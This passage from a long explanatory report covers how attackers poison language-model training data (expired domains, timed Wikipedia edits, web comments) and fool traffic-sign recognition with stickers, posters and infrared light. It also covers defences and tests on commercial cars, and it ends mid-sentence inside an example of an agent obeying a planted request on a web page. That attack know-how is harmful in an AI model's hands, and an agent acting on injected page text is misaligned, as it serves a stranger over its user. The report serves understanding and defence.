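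The largest model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and results up to that size disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues' attack got stronger with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, and they expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite when they trained models to prefer one company to its rival, such as Citroën to Renault. With 0.1% poisoned data, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean instruction tuning reduced that difference to 2.6 points, compared with 7.4 points in a model of 65 million parameters. How well a backdoor survives in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a planted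 opinion survives in another.

Poisoned data can also teach a model false facts without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. Checking the models' answers against a database of known biomedical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The team simulated the attack and did not publish the false articles on the web.

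### Buying domains and timing edits

All of these experimenters put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider first has to get it there, and Anthropic thinks this was always the harder part. An attacker who could guarantee one page a place in the training data could have made that page longer to add more poison.

One of the two poisoning methods shown in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset of web addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. Even a new dataset was vulnerable, because it had taken nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release, an attacker could have bought expired domains accounting for 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total.

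The researchers bought several such domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images to anyone, but tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was taken. The English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, mostly to within half an hour. An attacker could therefore edit the article shortly before then, leaving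 volunteers little time to react, and about 32% of reversals took more than an hour anyway. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would have made it into the snapshot with the best timing. The figure was higher for most of the other languages they checked. They made no edits, and the estimate ignores bans and limits on how fast one person can edit.

After the researchers reported the problem, the makers of six image datasets published fingerprints of the original images, and the most popular download tool added an option to check downloads against them. Three datasets released later still had no fingerprints. The researchers also told Wikipedia, and suggested copying the articles in random order or delaying each snapshot by a day so volunteers could correct it.

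### Comments and contractors

An attacker doesn't need to own a page or edit an encyclopedia if the page accepts comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that most developers of open models draw on. When they swapped existing comments for their own, 71.9% of these survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Then 5.5% of the pages passed the filters for quality and language. The chance for a random page is therefore

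0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, though Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who looked for comment sections first would need to post about 6,300 comments, which an automated script could easily do.

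This makes the attack look easier than it probably is. The comments averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of the documents in the 250-document experiment. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish but keeps about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose. They tested posting only on their own copies of websites, which lack the spam protection that real ones may have. They also considered advertisements, but these don't work because the crawler saves the page before the ad has loaded.

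Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes fewer examples than during pretraining, but a stranger can't reach fine-tuning data by posting on the web. Developers often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how practical this would be.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

To check whether anyone had already used their domain attack, Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

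The closest thing to a real poisoning campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers. The model's developers excluded the network's sites from their own data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia pages that cite the network's articles as sources. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported that the network's content was in Common Crawl, with signs that language models had absorbed it.

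Whether this has changed what chatbots tell people is much less clear. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites another study, which tested four chatbots with 13 prompts sent from two cities. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to websites connected to the Kremlin. The choice of prompts may explain much of the gap.

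Neither figure shows that training was the cause, because a chatbot with a search tool can quote a page it has just found. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data".

The best evidence that a government's output changes models through training comes from research on ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied training data, models they had trained further, and commercial chatbots. They write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that news produced by the Chinese state was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set. Commercial models could recite some of this news, and adding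 more of it to a model's training data changed the model's answers. Waight and colleagues describe this as influence through the information environment, not direct control. It is an integrity attack only if somebody published the articles in order to reach AI systems, but the articles enter the model by the same route an attacker would use.

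## How stickers and patterns make a driving system misread a road sign

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model. Unlike poisoned data, it can work on a model trained on clean data. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice in a digital image, but on a road sign it has to be strong enough for a camera to register, so attackers disguise it as graffiti or advertising, or make it with light that people can't see.

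### Why a small change can flip the answer

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear classifier, which gives each pixel a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*

Suppose that a positive score means "stop sign" and a negative one "speed limit", and that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker who may change each pixel by at most *ε* does the most damage by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way. If *m* is the average absolute weight and *n* the number of pixels, they lower it by

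*ε* × *m* × *n*

If a picture has 10,000 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.01, an attack that changes each pixel by 0.02, or 2% of its range, lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. A stop sign with a score of +1.5 then drops to −0.5, and the classifier labels it a speed limit sign.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its effects mostly cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is *ε* × *m* × √*n*, which is 0.02 here, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. A classifier can therefore cope well with dirt and camera noise and still fail against a pattern an attacker has chosen.

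An attacker who knows a deep network's weights can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues treated a nonlinear network as linear near the picture and moved every pixel by a fixed amount, *ε*, in the direction that raises the loss. With *ε* at 0.25, this single step raised a network's error rate on handwritten digits from about 1% to 89.4%, though people can still read the altered digits easily. Later attacks usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

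So the recipe also works on deep networks, but researchers disagree about why. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, since engineers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this explanation in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, using an algorithm that finds exactly where a network switches from one linear rule to another along a straight line between two inputs. On several networks, the results contradicted a core assumption of the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues had also expected resistance to adversarial examples to require more nonlinearity, but networks with a built-in protection against them seemed to be less nonlinear in practice.

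Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute these errors to patterns in the training data. A classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that mean nothing to a person, and an attacker can make these "non-robust features" indicate a different class by changing the picture slightly. To test this, they altered training pictures slightly so that a model put them in a different class, and then labelled them with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled. But a new model trained on them did well on ordinary test pictures with correct labels, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

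That is strong evidence that such features exist, but it doesn't show that every adversarial example uses them, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared each attacked model with four others trained the same way from different random starting points. Some adversarial examples changed the output of all the models, while others exploited a blind spot in just one. When the researchers applied small rotations, crops and colour changes to examples designed to fool only one model, about 86% went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of standard adversarial examples. A road sign undergoes similar changes as a car approaches, so an attack on a real sign probably can't depend on blind spots.

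Another explanation is that a network typically represents more features than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. The features therefore overlap, and a change aimed at one also affects others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, though networks can be vulnerable without it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also calls superposition "at least one causal factor". The explanations are compatible, since the data may determine which features a network learns, while the shortage of dimensions may determine how they overlap.

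These last two accounts also explain why an attack on one model often works on another. Models trained on similar data learn similar features, and Stevinson and colleagues found that these models also pack the features in similar ways. In their small artificial models, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements of features became more alike.

### From pixels to a real sign

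A pattern calculated for one photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. The attacker also can't repaint the sky behind the sign, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with all of this in a single optimisation problem. They looked for the pattern *δ* that minimises

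*λ*‖*M*·*δ*‖ + *NPS* + average over *xᵢ* of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M*·*δ*)), *y*\*)

*J* is the classifier's loss for the wrong label *y*\* that the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45", and it is low when the classifier *f* confidently gives that label. The average runs over many pictures *xᵢ* of the sign. Some are real photographs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and others are copies that the researchers cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. *Tᵢ* turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each picture. The same pattern has to do well across all of them, which is why it still works on the road.

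The mask *M* is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues chose these parts by first letting the pattern cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing only a few places. They then placed the mask where the changes had concentrated and shaped it like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore it.

The term *λ*‖*M*·*δ*‖ penalises visible changes, and a larger *λ* gives a fainter pattern. *NPS*, the non-printability score, penalises colours the printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, so a colour that exactly matches one of them adds nothing to the score.

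The team tested the method on two classifiers they had built, one for 17 kinds of American sign and one for German signs with American stop signs added. They photographed the altered stop signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed the signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled as the attacker's chosen speed limit.

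| Alteration | Classifier | From fixed positions | From a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a stop sign with faint changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti | American | 66.7% | |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The classifiers read the unaltered sign correctly throughout the drive-by tests and nearly always in the team's own photographs, so the stickers clearly caused the errors. In some cases, though, the wrong label scored only slightly higher than the right one. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The attackers also knew the classifiers' weights.

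A bigger limitation is that the researchers cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With roughly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The rates for any wrong label were 90% and 100%, respectively.

### Hiding signs and making false ones appear

The software in a moving car needs a detector to find signs, because no one crops the images for it. The detector proposes many boxes in each camera frame, scores what each might contain, and keeps those that score above a threshold. Some detectors also identify the sign, while others pass the box to a separate classifier. An attack on a detector must work wherever the sign is in the frame and whatever its size, and the boxes may shift from frame to frame. Another group reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently)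 fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that stop signs designed to fool a classifier did not fool two standard detectors.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) adapted the sticker method to make detectors miss a stop sign. In a laboratory video, a popular detector called YOLO v2 failed to recognise the altered sign in more than 85% of frames. The paper also reported early results for the opposite attack, in which harmless-looking stickers make the detector report an object that isn't there.

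A car that fails to detect a stop sign may drive through a junction, while one that detects a false 5 km/h sign on a motorway may brake hard in front of following traffic. An attacker can create a false sign without touching a real one, by putting the pattern on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, make such patterns with an image generator. Their method, DiffSign, starts from a written description of a sign in which something else replaces the identifying features, such as a ghost in place of the word "STOP". It then adjusts the generator's starting noise and text input to reduce two losses. The first is low when a detector confidently reports the target sign, and the second is low when the picture matches the replacement text. To keep the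 generator from adding small signs to the background, the method crops the picture to the main object and optimises only that part.

The method exploits a difference in how people and detectors recognise signs. When the team removed the word from the stop sign, only 19% of human participants still recognised it, but the detector recognised it in 82% of images. In a separate survey, 21% of participants thought DiffSign's pictures were real signs, while 90% thought actual signs were real. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many of the pictures would look odd by the roadside.

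Ma and colleagues printed the patterns as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The false 5 km/h sign worked in at least 96.6% of frames by day and by night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. They had developed the stop sign against one detector, YOLO v5, but it also fooled six others, at rates from 64% to 100%. An older method that alters individual pixels had a success rate of 98.6% in simulation on the detector it was designed for and at most 20.4% on the seven others.

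A few misread frames might not affect a car that waits for several frames to agree before it acts. In simulated drives, DiffSign's false sign made a car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, while the older attacks never did. Ma and colleagues say this was mainly because the car detected the older patterns only when it was too close to react. They also tested the posters on production cars.

### Attacking with light

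Stickers stay on the sign, where an inspector can find them. An attacker can instead project a pattern with an ordinary video projector and switch it off afterwards, but people can see the projection. To avoid this, the attacker can use near-infrared light, which camera sensors pick up but human eyes don't. Many carmakers leave out the filter that would block it, because the filter costs money and makes the camera worse in the dark.

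Earlier infrared attacks shone a laser on the sign. According to Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, these attacks could make a classifier misread a sign but couldn't control which wrong label it gave, and they needed equipment worth thousands of dollars. Zimmer and colleagues instead use an infrared torch behind a printed transparent film to project a pattern of small squares onto the sign. The device costs less than $50 and fits behind a bush. The attack is black-box, so the attacker doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, but does need to see the probabilities it returns.

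The infrared attack works less well in brighter light. In digital tests on German signs, it made the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit chosen by the attacker 76% of the time in near darkness (10 lux), but only 15% of the time at 4,000 lux. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day. Changing one speed limit into another was easier. The simulation may understate the attack's success, since real infrared photographs fooled the classifier more often than simulated ones, and Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% in some road tests.

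In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mount a small fan with infrared lights on its blades in front of a road sign. As the fan spins, the camera records a glowing disc, while a person sees an almost transparent blur. The attacker can turn the lights on by remote control when a particular car approaches. With the lights off, the classifiers read the signs correctly in almost every test.

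The camera's exposure has to last at least one turn of the fan, or it captures only part of the pattern. Exposures in bright daylight are too short for this, so the attack works only indoors, at dusk or at night. In indoor tests with a 30-centimetre fan, one classifier misread a stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 metres. It misread a German 30 km/h sign in at least 96% of frames at 15 metres but in at most 17% at 5 metres. Recognising the sign that late may not help much, because a car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in 0.36 seconds.

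### Defences inside the model

**Adversarial training** is the most direct defence. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make:

choose *θ* to minimise the average of max over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*)

At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and trains it on the altered pictures with their correct labels. This cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same strength left the error rate at 86% or more, for the reason shown in the linear example.

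Adversarial training doesn't guarantee protection, and it prepares a model only for the kind and size of change used in training. Crawford and colleagues report that an adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, when each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. At 32 steps, attackers could manipulate even the sturdier features that such a network relies on. A sticker changes few pixels, but it changes them by far more than 32 steps.

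Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, because it makes the model give up features that help with ordinary prediction. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) shows this in a toy model with 100 features, 70 of them fragile. The training made the model drop exactly those 70. Elimadi had made the fragile features 30 times weaker than the others, so such a sharp split is unlikely in a real classifier.

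**Randomised smoothing** does come with a guarantee. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small alteration can't change the vote much, because the noisy copies of the altered picture largely overlap with those of the original. If a share *p* of the copies gets the winning label and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, no alteration smaller than

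*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With *σ* = 0.25 and 99% of the votes for "stop", *R* is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The software can only estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

The noise makes pictures harder to classify. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) got 67% accuracy with added noise on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For 49% of the pictures, they could guarantee a correct answer against alterations of size 0.5 or less. A sticker that covers 1,000 pixels and changes each of their three colour values by 0.5 has a size of about 27, far above that limit.

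**Certified patch defences** suit stickers better, because they are designed for an attacker who can change only a limited area, but by any amount. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) classifies copies of the picture, each with a different part masked, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the answers disagree, the software adds a second mask to each copy that gave a minority answer, and accepts that answer only if it stays the same under every second mask. If the classifier reads the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, a wrong answer always fails this test, because one of the second masks hides the patch. On ImageNet, this defence was 83.9% accurate on clean pictures and guaranteed a correct answer for 62.1% of pictures against one square patch covering 2% of the picture.

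Those figures are for a classifier and a single patch of known maximum size. But Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers, and a 30-centimetre infrared disc covers much of a speed-limit sign. The guarantee also helps little against DiffSign, where the whole poster is the attack, so there is no real sign underneath to recover.

Other defences try to find and remove suspicious patterns before the picture reaches the detector, but they offer no guarantee. Ma and colleagues tested three against DiffSign. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate the most, to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. For infrared attacks, a physical filter over the lens is a simpler remedy, though it worsens the camera's night vision.

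A fourth defence, ContraNet, checks whether a picture's content fits the detector's label. It caught DiffSign's patterns when they contained no text but missed some that did. Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to give more weight to the words on a sign. An attacker would then have to include readable words, which people also notice.

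## What sign attacks do to cars on sale

Three research groups designed patterns that hide road signs from detectors. They reported that the patterns also worked on detectors they weren't designed for, on average 51.6% of the time. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the same three attacks on four car models sold in the United States, and the success rate was 6.67%. This was the first large test of sign attacks on commercial cars, as the few earlier tests had each used a single car model.

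### Thirty combinations on a car park roof

All four cars were 2023 or 2024 models. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they drove. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, giving five functions to attack.

The team rebuilt three attacks that hide signs: RP2, Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method adapted to detectors; SIB, by Zhao and colleagues (2019); and FTE, by Jia and colleagues (2022). Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team calculated each pattern against two public detectors and relied on it to work on the cars too. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions make 30 combinations. The team tested each one three times, driving towards the sign at 5 mph on an empty car park roof in bright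 afternoon sun.

Earlier studies mostly measured the share of camera frames in which an attack worked. Drivers don't see individual frames, so Wang and colleagues checked the car's display instead. They counted an attack on a stop sign as successful if the car never displayed the sign before passing it, and an attack on a speed limit sign as successful if the new limit didn't appear as the car passed.

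The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Only two of the 30 combinations hid a sign. RP2 and SIB each hid the stop sign, in all three runs, from the car that recognises both kinds of sign. FTE failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success on a commercial car.

The two successes are more worrying than the low average suggests, because an attacker doesn't need a pattern that works on every car. Someone could rent a popular model, try patterns on it until one works, and use that pattern against other cars of the same model. But three runs in steady sunshine don't show how well such a pattern would work in other weather.

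Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems generous because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands and none from the fifth.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

In another experiment, the team showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present every time. Their software stores a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed that position, which Wang and colleagues call **spatial memorization**. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for only about three seconds.

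To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the software could detect it. To make a false sign appear, the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose that the camera takes 20 frames as the car approaches, that an attack works in each frame with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, and that one detection is enough for the software to store the sign. Then

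chance of hiding a sign in all 20 frames = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

chance of a false sign in at least one frame = 1 − 0.1²⁰ ≈ 1

So an attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames fools the car on only about 12% of approaches, while a false sign with the same success rate is almost certain to work. Even a false sign that works in 10% of frames would fool the car on 88% of approaches. The real difference is probably smaller, because frames aren't independent (glare can spoil several in a row) and the software may need to see a sign in more than one frame before accepting it.

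The paper's own metric allows for the time the software needs. It divides the approach, of length *d*, into *n* stretches and uses the attack's success rate per frame in each stretch, *fᵢ*. If the car travels at speed *v* and the software needs time *t* to store a sign, there are *d*/(*vt*) chances to store it on the way. The estimated success rates for a whole approach are

hiding = product over *i* of *fᵢ*^(*d*/(*nvt*))

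false sign = 1 − product over *i* of (1 − *fᵢ*)^(*d*/(*nvt*))

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five stretches of a car's approach. Hiding a sign then works on 3% of approaches, because it must succeed in every stretch, while a false sign works on 97%, because it only has to succeed in one. A simple average over frames would give 50% for both.

The experiment showed that one second is enough for a car to store a sign, but it did not establish the minimum time. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged their estimates over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The table gives their results for hiding a printed stop sign from public detectors at distances of up to 30 metres.

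| Attack | Original detector, average per frame | Original detector, whole approach | Six other detectors, average per frame | Six other detectors, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it works poorly at just one distance. RP2 hid the sign from its original detector in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from between 5 and 10 metres.

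SIB also has a version that creates a false stop sign. On the original detector, its success rate per frame was about a third of the hiding version's, but the estimated success rate over a whole approach is 87.6% for the false sign and 45.1% for hiding. On the six other detectors, the estimates are 64.2% for the false sign and 12.4% for hiding.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled has it. Stored maps don't explain the failures either, because no map would include signs that researchers had just put up on a roof.

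The low speed probably made it harder to hide the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. By the paper's formula, the software had six times as many chances to store the sign at 5 mph as it would have at 30 mph. The 6.67% may therefore understate what these attacks can do on a road.

Wang and colleagues didn't try false signs on the four cars. Ma and colleagues tested their DiffSign posters on cars from two leading brands, without access to the software, and report a success rate of 97% across two kinds of sign and several positions. The attacks and test conditions differ too much for memory to explain the whole difference, but both the theory and the road tests suggest that false signs are a bigger threat to current cars than hidden ones.

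### Earlier demonstrations and the makers' replies

Researchers had already found a similar imbalance with lane markings. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a lane line from a Tesla, but the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. Creating a false line took only a few small stickers at a junction. With automatic steering on, the car followed the stickers across the junction into the oncoming lane. The lab suspects that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would explain why lines were hard to hide and perhaps also why a few stickers could pass for one.

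The lab also got the car to turn on its wipers in dry weather by showing its camera a calculated image on a screen. Tesla replied that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen. It dismissed the lane attack as "not a real-world concern", saying that a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to.

In 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a piece of black tape about two inches long could make the cameras in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3. McAfee had started with four carefully designed stickers and kept removing them, but the camera still misread the sign. When the driver switched on cruise control by tapping a lever twice, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

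The trick seemed to work only with the first version of that cruise control function. Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers, made the camera. In a very limited test, a newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car read the sign correctly. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye didn't consider the tape an attack, because it thought a person could misread the sign too. It added that it had designed the camera for driver assistance, not autonomous driving.

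In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian, which they call a phantom, onto a road, and a Tesla Model X braked from 18 to 14 mph. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a roadside screen for half a second, the car stopped. Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an article republished by the researchers' university, reports that 0.42 seconds was enough to fool the Tesla reliably, and that an eighth of a second was enough for a separate Mobileye device. In Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, a drone projected a false speed limit onto a building, and the Mobileye device, which informs the driver but doesn't control the car, reported that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h.

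A phantom is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a person would also see a stop sign. The software correctly identifies the picture as a stop sign but treats it as a real one. Mobileye defended this behaviour. According to the researchers, quoted in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, the company said its system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough".

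Tesla at first declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function. The researchers replied that this function did not affect the car's braking for the pedestrian, or a test in which projected lane lines made the car steer towards oncoming traffic. Tesla later repeated that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

### The risk on the road

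An attentive driver can deal with some of these attacks. A car takes several seconds to speed up to 85 mph in a 35 mph zone, so the driver has time to brake. Sudden braking is harder to correct, because the car has already slowed by the time the driver reacts. Drivers are also less attentive than Tesla assumes in its replies. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers who studied phantom attacks, points out that people use Autopilot as an autopilot and don't keep their full attention on the road.

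A map that stores speed limits would expose the McAfee attack, because it would show 35 where the camera reads 85. It would help less at roadworks, where a temporary sign is supposed to override the usual limit.

A second sensor can expose a projected pedestrian, which has no depth. Charlie Miller, then head of autonomous vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that the phantoms wouldn't have worked on most truly autonomous cars. These carry lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, so a picture on a billboard doesn't affect it. Lidar offers little protection against stickers on a real sign or a printed poster on a board, because it can confirm that a flat object is there but the car still depends on the camera to read it.

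The Tesla in the phantom tests had radar and ultrasonic sensors, yet it braked for an object that only the camera detected. Nassi and colleagues attribute this to a "better safe than sorry" policy. A car that braked only when its sensors agreed would brake less often for phantoms, but it might also hit a real pedestrian whom the other sensors missed. Ben Nassi expects such a system to have some accidents.

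None of these demonstrations was a malicious attack on a road. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote in January 2020 that nobody had encountered such attacks outside research, which they attributed to the attackers' risk of exposure. A month later, in Beene (2020), *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1 in an automated driving test*, McAfee's Steve Povolny called real attacks "quite improbable" until cars are truly autonomous. Both statements are almost seven years old, and driverless taxis now carry passengers. The lack of reports is also weak evidence that cars are safe from phantoms, because a driver whose car brakes for a sign that lasts half a second may never learn why.

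The risk to today's cars seems real but limited. Vandals can already cause crashes by removing a stop sign, which affects human drivers too. An adversarial pattern, however, can affect one model of car while people nearby see nothing wrong.

In newer, end-to-end driving models, a single network turns camera images into steering and speed, often without a separate sign detector. An attacker then has to change how the car drives, and a pattern that fools a public sign detector may not do that. The network also doesn't have to store signs by a fixed rule, so the advantage of faking signs over hiding real ones may be larger or smaller than in the cars that Wang and colleagues tested. It may learn from the surroundings that a stop sign on a motorway is implausible, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

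Vision-language driving models, which process text as well as images, could detect that a DiffSign poster lacks the word "STOP". But they may also respond to words unrelated to traffic rules, which would let an attacker influence the car without a calculated pattern.

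## How text that a model reads comes to be obeyed

An agent that reads web pages and emails for its user may likewise act on words that have nothing to do with its task.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The agent can open web pages and add items to the user's shopping list. Near the bottom of the page, the author has written a sentence asking any AI assistant to put basil seeds on the reader's list. The agent writes a good summary and also adds the basil seeds. The user never asked for them, and the page's author had no account, password or other access to the agent.

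### From a web page to an action

Software puts the system prompt, tool descriptions and the user's request into the model's context, with a role marker before each message. OpenAI's format for its open-weight models has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The application, not the model, assigns the roles (OpenAI, 2024).

The model first calls the tool that opens the page. The software then adds the page's text to the end of the context, after a marker that labels it as tool output. The model now receives one long list of tokens, perhaps 500 from the developer, 15 from the user and 2,000 from the page.

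Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. A standard model uses the same table of vectors for all text, as Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out. The word "add" therefore starts as the same vector in the developer's description of the shopping-list tool as it does on the tomato page. After that, a mechanism called attention lets earlier tokens influence later ones. At the position where the model is about to write, it calculates

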